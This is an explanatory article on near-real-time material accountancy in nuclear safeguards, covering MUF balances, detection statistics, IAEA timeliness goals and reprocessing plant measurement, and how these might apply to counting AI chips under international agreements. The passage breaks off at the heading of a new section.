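# Near-real-time accountancy and how often AI chip balances should be closed

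## What a material balance is and why its timing matters

Material accountancy is the bookkeeping that inspectors use to check that a party to an agreement still has the goods it declared. It is most developed in nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not turn civil uranium and plutonium into weapons. At the end of each period, traditionally a year, the operator of a nuclear plant takes an inventory and compares it with the stock that the records imply. This comparison is the material balance. Closing a balance means taking the inventory and making the comparison, and the balance period is the time between two closings.

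A yearly balance can reveal a loss only after the year has ended. If plutonium leaves a plant in the first week of January and no other check catches it, inspectors learn of the loss almost twelve months later. If all dates are equally likely, the average wait is six months. The IAEA (2022) estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* that a state with everything else prepared would need only one to three weeks to turn separated plutonium compounds into the metal parts of a weapon. Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) shortens the wait by having the operator close the balance every few days while the plant runs, estimating any material that cannot be measured during operation. The same timing problem now arises for the specialised chips used to train AI systems, since some proposals for international agreements would have inspectors account for those too.

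### The balance equation

The gap between the books and the inventory has a name, material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book stock, and the last is the stock found. A positive MUF means less material was found than the books imply, and a negative MUF means more was found. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in one inventory affects both balances, with opposite signs.

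NRTA was developed for reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate the plutonium and uranium from the radioactive fission products. The plutonium moves through the plant's tanks and pipes in solution. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses a model of a large plant that handles 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. Each working day, three batches of 16.73 kg of plutonium enter the process, and two product batches of 25 kg each leave it, along with 0.2 kg in waste. About 450.6 kg is in the process at any time.

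Over five working days, receipts come to 250.95 kg and shipments, with the waste, to 251.00 kg. The book stock at the end is therefore 450.55 kg. Suppose the operator's inventory then finds 444.55 kg:

MUF = 450.60 + 250.95 − 251.00 − 444.55 = 6.00 kg

That is three-quarters of a significant quantity, the amount whose loss the system is designed to detect. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kg for plutonium, roughly the quantity with which it cannot rule out someone building a nuclear explosive.

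### Why MUF is not zero without theft

An honest operator could easily report the same 6 kg. Operators determine the quantity of plutonium in solution by measuring the volume, taking a sample and analysing it in a laboratory, and each step introduces some error. Some material, called hold-up, also stays in pipes, filters and vessels. Operators mostly estimate hold-up from models, with larger uncertainties than in ordinary accountancy measurements. Clerical mistakes add further error.

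Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, some too high and some too low, so they partly cancel over many measurements. A systematic error, such as one caused by a slightly miscalibrated tank, stays the same through a whole series, so it adds up, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

In the model plant, systematic error grows much faster than random error. Avenhaus and colleagues assume that each input measurement has a random error and a systematic error, both 1%, or 0.167 kg per batch. A five-day period has 15 input batches. The total random error grows with the square root of the number of batches and reaches 0.65 kg, while the total systematic error grows in proportion to the number of batches and reaches 2.5 kg. After 60 periods and 900 batches, the random error is 5 kg and the systematic error is 151 kg.

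The errors in all the terms of the equation combine to give the standard deviation of the balance, σ, which is the typical size of the difference that error alone would produce. In the model plant, σ is 4 kg for one five-day period. For the full 300 working days, it is 154 kg if the systematic errors persist, but 20.8 kg if the operator recalibrates after every period and systematic errors in the inventory are negligible. 154 kg is about 1% of the 15 tonnes of plutonium that pass through the plant in that time, which matches the uncertainty the IAEA expects for a plutonium reprocessing balance.

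### Turning the difference into a test

To decide when a MUF is too large for error to explain, inspectors set a threshold and treat any MUF above it as a sign of loss. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the MUF exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing. The detection probability, or power, is the chance that it does so when a loss of a given size has occurred. Inspectors choose the false-alarm probability first and keep it small, because every alarm leads to an investigation. The IAEA gives 1% as an example, and Avenhaus and colleagues use 5%.

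The mathematics for a single period is short. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF scatters around zero with standard deviation σ. It exceeds 1.645σ in 5% of periods and 2.326σ in 1%. Call this multiplier z, so that the threshold is zσ. If an amount M is missing, MUF scatters just as widely but around M, and the alarm sounds whenever the error exceeds zσ − M. The chance of that is

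Detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below x. With M = 0 the formula gives back the false-alarm probability. For the model plant, with σ = 4 kg, it gives these values:

| Plutonium missing in one period | Detection probability at 5% false alarms | Detection probability at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% | 1% |
| 4 kg | 26% | 9% |
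| 8 kg | 64% | 37% |
| 13.2 kg | 95% | 83% |

The MUF of 6 kg in the example falls below the 5% threshold, which is 6.6 kg, and so raises no alarm. A loss exactly as large as the threshold has an even chance of detection. (Avenhaus and colleagues print 1.8 kg for that case, but this does not follow from their own formula, under which a loss of 1.8 kg would raise an alarm only about 12% of the time.)

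The chance of detecting a loss depends on the ratio of the loss to σ, and on a yearly balance of a large plant that ratio is low. At 1% of 10 tonnes, σ is 100 kg. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is then 6%, barely above the false-alarm probability of 5%, and a loss would have to be about 330 kg to be detected with 95% probability. A yearly balance therefore detects losses poorly as well as late, and Avenhaus and colleagues give both defects as the reasons for interest in additional inventories.

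The calculation also assumes that the operator's figures are genuine, which safeguards cannot take for granted. A diverter may report the true remaining stock and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. The MUF test applies in that case. Or the diverter may remove material without changing the records. MUF then looks normal, and only an inspector's own measurement of the containers can reveal that material is missing. The IAEA therefore checks the operator's data before relying on the balance.

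### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Diversion is the removal of accounted material for a use that the agreement forbids. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt when someone takes a significant quantity in a single action, and protracted when small amounts add up to a significant quantity over a balance period. Those definitions suit a yearly balance, but when the operator closes balances every few days, it is more useful to call a diversion abrupt if the diverter completes it within one balance period and protracted if it extends over many.

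If a diverter takes 12 kg from the model plant within one five-day period, the loss is three times σ, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 91% chance of detecting it. If the diverter spreads the same loss evenly over 60 periods, only 0.2 kg goes missing in each, and the chance of an alarm in any one period is 5.5%, compared with 5% when nothing is diverted. Closing balances frequently therefore helps most against sudden losses. Testing many short balances separately can make slow losses harder to detect than a single test of the total would.

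### From plutonium to chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic used to train and run machine-learning models. Developers of the largest models link thousands of these chips in data centres, which gives the parties to an agreement something physical to count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, focuses on rules for large-scale training because they look relatively tractable to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips to be monitored to rule out prohibited large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes chain-of-custody records and inventory audits among the possible verification tools.

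The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material has some merit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both have civil and military uses, require heavy investment, come from a concentrated supply chain and can be counted. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not find them, which arguably makes accounting more important for chips than for nuclear material.

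Chip diversion is already a concern under United States export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators know only of the schemes they have uncovered. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion. A system of accounts would record each sale as a shipment in the seller's ledger and a receipt in the buyer's. The IAEA already matches such pairs of entries for nuclear material.

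The accounts would look different because plutonium in solution is bulk material and chips are items. Bulk material is a liquid, a gas, a powder, or a mass of small pieces without individual identities. Inspectors have to measure it, and a nonzero MUF is normal. Items are individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or chips with serial numbers. Inspectors count them and check their identities. For items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate.

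Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips at the start of a quarter, receives 12,000 and ships 3,000 abroad. The book stock is 109,000. Inspectors find 108,600:

MUF = 100,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 − 108,600 = 400 chips

The shortfall may have an innocent explanation even though no instrument has misread anything. Perhaps 320 of the chips were still on a lorry during the count because the buyer had recorded their receipt on the invoice date. This is a cut-off error, which arises at closing from chips in transit, late reports or records that refer to different dates. Perhaps a technician threw away 50 failed chips without recording it. That leaves 30 chips, and inspectors know from the list which serial numbers to look for, an advantage that no plutonium balance offers. If the country holds several models of chip, the balance also needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which expresses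 a mixed stock as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

Counting is exact only if each object is what its label claims. The IAEA warns of dummy fuel assemblies left in place of real ones, and of material borrowed from another site for the duration of an inspection. Both tricks would work with chips. Inspectors need not open every server to look for dummies, however. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

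n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number of false ones and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. Among 100,000 chips, a random sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one of 1,000 dummies, provided that the inspectors recognise a dummy when they examine it. For 100 dummies the sample has to grow to 2,277.

A material balance, whether of plutonium or of chips, covers only goods that have been entered in the books. Baker recounts that an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An agreement on chips would need other means, such as intelligence and inspections of suspect sites, to find a secret factory or data centre. For chips on the books, a complete list of serial numbers removes most of the measurement error but does not make missing chips any quicker to discover. If a chip leaves its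 data centre the day after a yearly count, the books will still list it as present for another 364 days.

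## How nuclear safeguards set a deadline for detection

Whether a loss can safely go unnoticed for 364 days depends on what someone could do with the missing goods in that time. The IAEA first estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into weapon components. It then sets a detection time to match, sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, and schedules inspections often enough to meet that goal. An agreement on AI chips could follow the same steps, but it would have to start instead by estimating how long it would take to get from diverting chips to the result the agreement forbids.

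### Putting numbers on "timely" and "significant"

The objective of the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but the agreement does not give figures for "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA referred the problem to a group of technical experts, who in 1977 proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The experts offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

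The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA includes an allowance for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, so these figures are larger than the amounts that would end up inside a weapon. Critics have long thought them too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group for which Cochran worked, proposed cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. It estimated that a builder with low technical capability needs 3 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton weapon, while a builder with high capability needs 1 kg.

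A lower significant quantity would make the inspectors' task much harder. In a five-day balance of the model reprocessing plant, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting a loss would fall from 64% for 8 kg to 8% for 1 kg. Cochran adds that a much smaller quantity could also change the estimated conversion times.

### Conversion time and what it assumes

Conversion time is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device. It depends mainly on the material's form when it is diverted. The table lists the IAEA's current estimates alongside the timeliness goals in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

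| Material diverted | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds and mixtures, such as oxides, nitrates and fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

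The times are longer for material that needs more steps. Metal needs only casting and machining, while a compound has to be converted to metal first. Irradiated fuel has to be reprocessed before that conversion, and low-enriched uranium has to be enriched further. The IAEA calls the material in the first three rows "direct-use" because it can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor, and it calls everything in the last row "indirect-use".

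All these estimates assume that the state already has every conversion and manufacturing plant it needs, possibly in secret. They also assume that its engineers have tested the processes, for example by making dummy components from substitute materials, and have built, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates exclude the time needed to carry the material to the conversion plant, to assemble the device, and to do anything after that.

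Cochran checked the shortest estimate against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, whose non-nuclear parts were ready before the last of the uranium arrived. He inferred from production and shipping records that Los Alamos made the final uranium components in nine days or less. He therefore considers 7–10 days reasonable for metal. He accepts one week for compounds but finds three weeks too generous, because a small shielded laboratory could turn enough plutonium for a few weapons into metal within days.

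If plutonium is diverted slowly, the warning time after the last removal could be shorter than the table implies. Uranium reached Los Alamos in batches over about a year, so work on the early batches could begin before the last one arrived. Someone who removed 8 kg of plutonium over many months could likewise start converting the early removals, and might have finished most of the conversion by the time the final few hundred grams left the plant.

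### From the deadline to an inspection schedule

In the 2001 edition of its glossary, which Cochran quotes, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and said it should correspond approximately to conversion time. The timeliness goals are the target detection times that inspectors use in planning for abrupt diversion of a significant quantity. For protracted diversion, the IAEA has a separate goal of being able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole balance period. The one-month deadline therefore covers a theft of 8 kg of separated plutonium in a single action. If a diverter takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month for a year, inspectors rely on the yearly balance to detect it.

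A one-month goal implies about twelve checks a year, a three-month goal four, and a one-year goal one. The interval must also leave time for analysis. If laboratory results take ten days, checks must happen about every twenty days to keep the total delay within a month.

Ordinary reporting is too slow for the shortest goal. States must report inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a shipment on 1 March may not be reported until 30 April, 60 days later. To get data sooner, inspectors can consult the records at the plant, or the operator can enter data in a secure electronic mailbox as the work proceeds. The IAEA uses such mailboxes to support short-notice inspections.

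Most of the checks between yearly inventories are interim inventory verifications, which leave the official balance open. Inspectors compare the material present with the book stock on the date of the check, mainly to see whether a large amount has disappeared. For a full closing, the operator first clears as much hold-up as possible from the equipment. Inspectors then verify the inventory, and the state reports the MUF.

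In a store of sealed containers this is fairly easy, since inspectors can count the containers, examine the seals and measure a sample. Bulk material is harder, because comparing the book with the stock again produces a MUF, and some of the stock may be inside running equipment. *Conceptual Design Study of Fast Reactor Metal Fuel Cycle Facilities for Commercialization*, by Ambai, Washiya and colleagues, treats this as a design problem for future Japanese plants. Plants that handle plutonium need interim verifications to meet the timeliness goals, and at high throughput the designers also have to keep the MUF at each verification sufficiently small. Statistically, an interim verification amounts to a short balance closed with less complete measurements.

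### Are the goals too long?

Cochran found it "puzzling" that the IAEA allows a month to detect the loss of material that a prepared state could convert in 7–10 days. By the IAEA's figures, a state that diverted plutonium metal immediately after a check could have finished components about three weeks before the deadline. For compounds, the margin is between nine days and about three weeks. The goals for the other materials fit better, but they match only the longest conversion estimates, which are three months for irradiated fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state working at the fastest rate in the table would finish before every deadline.

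The IAEA's documents suggest a partial defence of the one-month goal for unirradiated material. The IAEA developed its goals on the assumption that any state might be able to process diverted material, whatever was known about its industry. Few states are likely to have secret conversion plants, tested processes and a weapon complete except for its nuclear components, so in most cases detection within a month would give early warning. The assumption explains why the conversion times are short, but not why the goal is longer than they are, because the goal rests on it too.

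Cost and deterrence probably account for more of the gap. Safeguards agreements oblige the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and a one-week goal would raise checks at each site from about 12 to 52 a year. Late detection can also deter, since a government that expects to be exposed in the fifth week may decide against diversion even if it could have its components by then. The IAEA counts the risk of early detection as a deterrent, but says the effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

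Cochran also argues that one month is too short for diplomacy. He thinks a prepared state would finish its weapon components before the IAEA's staff could write a report and its Board of Governors could refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Closing the balance more often would not solve this, because detection on the first day would still leave only one to three weeks to respond if the state held a plutonium compound. Gaining more time would require keeping the material in a form that takes longer to convert, or noticing preparations for a weapon before any diversion.

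Practice may also fall short of the goals. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

### How state-level approaches loosened the fixed goals

From the late 1980s the IAEA set the frequency of inspections through its Safeguards Criteria, a standard list of activities for each type of facility and material. The same one-month goal applied to separated plutonium whether a country had a large nuclear industry or a single research laboratory. In 2001 the IAEA began to allow differences between countries, starting with those it had more information about.

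Those states had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and locations. The IAEA had also drawn what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in each state remained in peaceful activities. It can draw this conclusion only if it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. That finding undermines the assumption that secret conversion plants already exist, so the detection time can be longer.

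Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which found that a small, hurriedly built reprocessing plant could be running four to six months after construction began and deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A state that had to build such a plant after diverting spent fuel would need at least four months, compared with the one to three months in the table. But the state could build the plant first and then divert the fuel, so the longer detection time is safe only while the IAEA can expect to notice the construction. This is one reason it matters that the agency re-examines the broader conclusion every year.

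In 2014 the IAEA had customised approaches for 53 states, all with the broader conclusion, and planned to develop them gradually for the rest. To design one, IAEA analysts map the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain weapon-usable material. One route might be to divert spent fuel, reprocess it in secret and convert the plutonium to metal. The analysts then decide how often and how thoroughly to look for each step. By 2022 the IAEA had redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on such a route, so the deadline can now depend on the state's capabilities as well as the material.

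The IAEA has kept fixed goals. It said in 2014 that, in states without the broader conclusion, it would still check declared facilities mainly through activities based on the Safeguards Criteria. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington think tank, noted that even the guidelines for states with the broader conclusion still required minimum timeliness goals. It complained that the IAEA's yearly implementation report no longer showed whether inspectors had met those goals.

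A customised approach can also replace a fixed deadline with a probability, such as the chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. This allows inspections on random dates. Four visits a year on independently chosen random dates have a 29% chance of including at least one in the 30 days after a diversion. Twelve such visits have a 64% chance, whereas twelve evenly spaced visits would guarantee one. However, random visits prevent a diverter from waiting for an inspection to end and then counting on a month without another.

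### A yearly balance against a one-month goal

The weakness of a yearly inventory is clearest at large reprocessing plants, whose product, separated plutonium, falls under the one-month goal. The main difficulty is establishing how much plutonium is there, rather than getting access, because safeguards agreements allow continuous inspection at plants with large amounts of plutonium. According to *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper, inspectors can verify the spent-fuel pond and the plutonium store with established procedures for stock that does not move, but the sections through which material flows need methods designed for the individual plant. Those methods have included NRTA since late 1990.

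Cochran concluded that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month undetected. He started from a pilot plant that each year processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel containing about 800 kg of plutonium. An accounting discrepancy of 0.5–1% makes the yearly uncertainty 4–8 kg, and 8 kg is one significant quantity. A plant ten times larger would have an uncertainty of up to 80 kg a year, or roughly 8 kg every five weeks. The calculation is crude because it treats a typical error as an amount a diverter can always remove undetected. If the discrepancy is one standard deviation, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch a loss of that size about a quarter of the time, which is still a poor detection rate for a system meant to detect the loss of a single significant quantity.

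In the model plant, a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) is roughly 1% of what arrives in an average month. If someone removes that much the day after a yearly closing, the next closing comes about eleven months after the one-month deadline. Even then, at the accuracy the IAEA expects, it is very unlikely to reveal the loss. To meet the deadline, the operator has to close a balance at least monthly, while plutonium is still moving through the tanks and pipes.

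## How a running reprocessing plant is balanced

A running plant is hard to balance because some of the plutonium is in equipment where nobody can measure it directly. Many plants extract plutonium in pulsed columns, tall vessels in which an acid solution and an organic solvent flow in opposite directions while pressure pulses mix them. Plutonium passes from one liquid to the other, so its concentration varies with height and a sample from one point is a poor guide to the total.

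To close a balance conventionally, the operator stops the feed, flushes the plutonium out of the columns and pipes, and collects it in tanks where workers can measure and sample it. Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015), in *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, describe a yearly inventory with a flushout at Rokkasho, Japan's large commercial plant. At H-Canyon, a United States government plant, staff drain the material into vessels and take inventory every two months. A flushout gives an accurate result, but Cipiti, in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, points out that the result can come months after a loss and that the flushout reduces production.

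NRTA avoids the shutdown by relying on a less complete inventory. This is practical because most of the plutonium in a running plant is held in tanks between process steps.

### The Karlsruhe reference plant

Between 1980 and 1982, specialists from West Germany, Japan, the United States and international safeguards bodies held a workshop at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre on what NRTA could achieve in a large plant. They worked from a paper design, which Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, sets out in detail. The plant would process 1,000 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel) a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. That is about 50 kg of plutonium on each of 200 operating days. Some 555 kg would be in process at any time, or eleven days' throughput:

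| Location | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| About 25 process tanks | 525 kg |
| Pulsed columns | 12 kg |
| Evaporator | 12 kg |
| Other extraction and oxidation equipment | 6 kg |

About 95% of the plutonium was in tanks, so the workshop decided that the operator would measure only the tanks, as far as possible with measurements the plant needs for its own operation. It assumed that the other 30 kg either stayed constant or varied by up to 10% around its average.

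### Fixing the closing time

All the figures in a balance have to refer to the same moment. In the reference plant, about 2 kg of plutonium moves down the line every hour, some of it in large batches. If a technician reads one tank just before it empties into the next, and reads the next tank just after, the same batch appears in the inventory twice.

The operator declares a closing time in advance. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) explain in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that Japanese operators choose a time when as much material as possible is in calibrated tanks and as little as possible is in pipes, pumps and evaporators. In the Karlsruhe plan, six to eight of the 25 tanks would be empty then. Only eight or nine would need a volume reading and only five or six a sample, presumably because staff would already have measured the batches in the others.

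Bean (2007), in *Aqueous Processing Material Accountability Instrumentation*, calls the result a "picture in time" of the plant's inventory, but the operator completes it only later. Level gauges read continuously, and the Karlsruhe measurement group thought staff could take the samples within an hour, provided no sampling head handled more than six. The laboratory might then need up to a week. The plant keeps running in the meantime, and the late results still apply to the declared closing time.

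### Measuring the tanks

The operator stirs each tank until the solution is uniform, takes a representative sample, and multiplies the solution's volume by the plutonium concentration the laboratory finds. A product tank holding 500 litres at 250 grams per litre contains 125 kg of plutonium. At the start of the process the solution has only 1–2 grams per litre, so a daily input batch containing 50 kg of plutonium takes up 25,000 to 50,000 litres.

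The usual level gauge is a set of dip tubes. Air bubbles slowly out of the bottom of each tube, and the pressure needed to push it out depends on the depth and density of the liquid above. Tubes ending at different depths let the operator work out both, and a calibration table converts the level to a volume. *Nuclear Material Monitoring for the Reprocessing Plant RT-1 at Mayak*, a paper by Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and colleagues about a Russian plant, reports that an uncertainty below 0.1% is routinely achievable with steady air flow and the right corrections.

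Concentration takes longer to measure. For the input solution, a laboratory can use a hybrid K-edge densitometer, which finds the uranium concentration from how strongly the sample absorbs X-rays, and the ratio of uranium to plutonium from the X-rays it emits. If the sample contains 200 grams of uranium per litre and 100 times as much uranium as plutonium, the plutonium concentration is 2 grams per litre.

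Mainka compared the alternatives for the workshop. Isotope dilution, a method based on mass spectrometry, had an error of about 1.2% on input samples, and a laboratory could analyse four in an eight-hour day. X-ray fluorescence alone had an error of up to 2% but allowed 24 samples a day. For the purified product, measuring the absorption of gamma rays had an error of 0.2–0.3%, compared with 0.1–0.3% for chemical titration, and was four times as fast.

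### Estimating what the columns and pipes hold

The simplest estimate for the equipment is a fixed figure, since an amount that is the same at both closings cancels out of the balance and doesn't affect MUF. But workshop participants had reasons to doubt that the amount would stay within 10% of its average. Gupta includes a warning from the measurement group, which had found short-term swings of around 50% in the acid levels of tanks at the Karlsruhe pilot plant and thought that the plutonium in the equipment probably fluctuated to a similar degree. Lovett and Hough proposed simulating column feeds whose average concentration drifted by 40–50%. If 12 kg in the columns changed in proportion between two closings, MUF would shift by 5–6 kg without any theft.

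A better estimate uses measurements of what flows into and out of the column. Lovett and Hough suggested multiplying the feed concentration by a constant for each column, which they assumed to be accurate to 5–10%. Of the three more detailed models that the workshop examined, one assumes that the concentration falls exponentially along the column. In the version by Canty, Spannagel and Voss, the plutonium in the liquid that is losing it is

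H = V × C × (1 − k) / ln(1/k)

where V is the volume of that liquid in the mixing section, C the concentration at the inlet and k the fraction of C that remains at the outlet. With 100 litres, 10 grams per litre at the inlet and one-thousandth of that at the outlet, H is about 145 grams. Multiplying the volume by the inlet concentration would have given 1,000 grams. The model has a similar term for the other liquid, and two more for the zones at the ends of the column where the liquids separate.

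Another model divides the column into a series of ideal stages and adds up their contents. The third starts from a known inventory in steady operation and corrects it for small changes in flow and concentration. In all three, a 10% increase in feed flow or concentration changes the estimated inventory roughly in proportion. All three are least reliable when the plant is starting up or malfunctioning, because they assume it is near a steady state.

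The operator has to test such models against real equipment. Ehinger and Johnson report that the Rokkasho operator built scale models of the columns and the evaporator for this purpose. Cipiti and colleagues doubt that models will get the error below 3–5%, but consider that good enough where the quantities are small. For example, a 5% error on 12 kg is 0.6 kg.

Hakkila, Barnes and colleagues (1989), in *Near-Real-Time Verification Approaches for the Process Area of Reprocessing Plants*, found that even a 25% uncertainty in the columns mattered little over a ten-day period in a plant with high throughput, because the errors in measuring transfers were larger. The uncertainty in the columns matters more over shorter periods, because it stays the same while transfer errors shrink as less material passes through. A batch evaporator is easier to balance, since the operator can close the balance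 when the evaporator is empty.

### Adding the transfers and calculating MUF

The operator then adds up everything that entered or left the process since the previous closing. The reference plant would receive one input batch a day and ship a product batch about every 61 hours. Counting waste and side streams, it would make about 28 transfers a day, most containing only a few grams of plutonium. The operator has to record correctly whether each transfer happened before or after the closing time.

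To judge the MUF, the operator also needs its standard deviation, σ. The workshop assumed the measurement errors in the table below, each with a random and a systematic part of the same size. The last column gives their contributions to σ over five operating days, in which the plant takes in five 50 kg batches and ships, on average, two 125 kg batches.

| Measurement | Assumed error | Contribution to σ |
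|---|---|---|
| Input tank | 1.0% | 2.7 kg |
| Product | 0.3% | 0.9 kg |
| Leached fuel cladding | 50% | 0.1 kg |
| Other solid and liquid waste | 25% | 0.3 kg |
| Opening and closing inventories of the tanks | 1.0% | 3.0 kg |
| All combined | | 4.2 kg |

The contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two largest account for nearly all of the total. The waste measurements are very inaccurate but add little, because the waste contains only about 73 kg of plutonium a year. The inventory figure uses the workshop's random error of about 2.1 kg for a single inventory. It leaves out systematic error, which the workshop expected to cancel. For example, a tank that reads 1% too high at both closings adds almost nothing to the difference if its contents are similar each time.

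The result is close to the 4 kg in the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues. It may be somewhat pessimistic, since the measurement group thought the operator could halve the error at the input tank, which would reduce σ to 3.4 kg. But it assumes that the 30 kg in the equipment never changes. If that amount is equally likely to be anywhere within 10% of its average at each closing, σ rises to 4.8 kg.

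With a constant equipment inventory and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 6.8 kg, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg within one period is 61%. With the fluctuating inventory, that chance falls to 51%. More elaborate tests use the whole sequence of balances rather than each balance separately.

An alarm does not immediately stop the plant. The workshop recommended that staff investigate in stages, looking for mistakes in the data, bias in the measurements, unmeasured losses and hidden inventory. If none of these explains the difference, the operator may have to clean out the equipment after all.

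### What limits the frequency

The workshop wanted the process to determine how often the balance is closed. A batch of solution stays in a tank for roughly 8 to 24 hours, and Gupta recommends completing the whole measurement within that time where possible. The inspector could then check the operator's figure while the solution was still there. Closing the balance more often than the tanks turn over would also mean measuring many of the same batches again.

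Laboratory work is usually slower than this. If a closing needs six samples and the laboratory can analyse four a day by isotope dilution, each closing uses a day and a half of the laboratory's capacity, not counting repeat measurements or routine work. If each result takes a week, daily closings would leave several balances incomplete at any time.

Cipiti and colleagues note that the plutonium product tank at Rokkasho has a five-day cycle. A daily balance based on precise measurements of the product would have to wait up to five days for the batch to finish, and then for the laboratory results. They give this as part of the reason interim inventories there are unlikely to happen more often than every ten days.

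Inspectors must also be able to verify the operator's measurements. The Karlsruhe measurement group worried most about the level gauges. Inspectors see only the gauge reading, so an operator could falsify it and remove solution. At 50 grams of plutonium per litre, 200 litres would contain 10 kg. The group suggested that inspectors independently compare the flows of liquid through the plant. To detect slow diversion, they would have to monitor about twice as many tanks as the operator samples.

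Inspectors also need their own samples, and the operator must declare its figures before seeing the inspectors' results. At Rokkasho, according to Ehinger and Johnson, the automatic sampling system could not take enough random samples at once to verify a monthly inventory. The IAEA therefore introduced checks about every ten days, each with fewer samples.

Shorter periods also bring diminishing returns in accuracy. If the reference plant closed its balance every day instead of every five days, σ would fall only from 4.2 to about 3.1 kg, because each balance would still contain the errors of two inventories.

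### What process monitoring adds

Between closings, inspectors can follow the plant through process monitoring, the continuous recording of quantities such as level, density, temperature and flow. Cipiti and colleagues give errors of only 0.1–1% for flowmeters and 0.05–1% for the pressure gauges that measure tank levels. They propose using these readings to balance the volume or mass in each part of the plant daily or even hourly. If one tank loses 200 litres and the next gains only 180, the discrepancy appears almost at once.

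However, a volume balance does not show how much plutonium the liquid contains. Suppose a tank holds 2,000 litres at 50 grams of plutonium per litre, and someone replaces 200 litres with acid. The volume is unchanged, but 10 kg of plutonium is gone and the concentration has fallen to 45 grams per litre. Cipiti and colleagues would look for such a change with spectrometers that determine the concentration from the light the solution absorbs, with an error of 1–2%. The spectrometers would easily detect a 10% drop. If someone replaced only 20 litres, 1 kg of plutonium would be missing, but the concentration would fall by only 1%, which is within the instrument's error.

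Combining the volume readings with concentrations and computer models yields a plutonium balance as often as anyone wants one. This balance has a larger uncertainty than one based on laboratory samples, and Cipiti and colleagues intend it mainly for detecting short diversions quickly. They still rely on the interim and yearly inventories to detect slow substitution.

International inspectors find it difficult to confirm that process data are genuine, which is partly why Cipiti and colleagues designed their method for domestic safeguards. Comparing instruments helps. At the Karlsruhe pilot plant, inspectors copied data by hand from the chart recorders of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson point out that these were the operator's own unauthenticated records, but that a convincing falsification would have required consistent changes on several recorders at once. Even if inspectors had confirmed every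 tank level, they would still have needed samples to determine the plutonium content.

Opinions differ on how much of the conventional inventory these methods could eventually replace. Cipiti hopes better monitoring could make flushouts unnecessary. The plan Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues describe for Mayak keeps periodic physical inventories alongside continuous monitoring, even though operators there cannot empty or clean many pieces of equipment beforehand and have to estimate their contents.

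## What the plant trials and routine use showed

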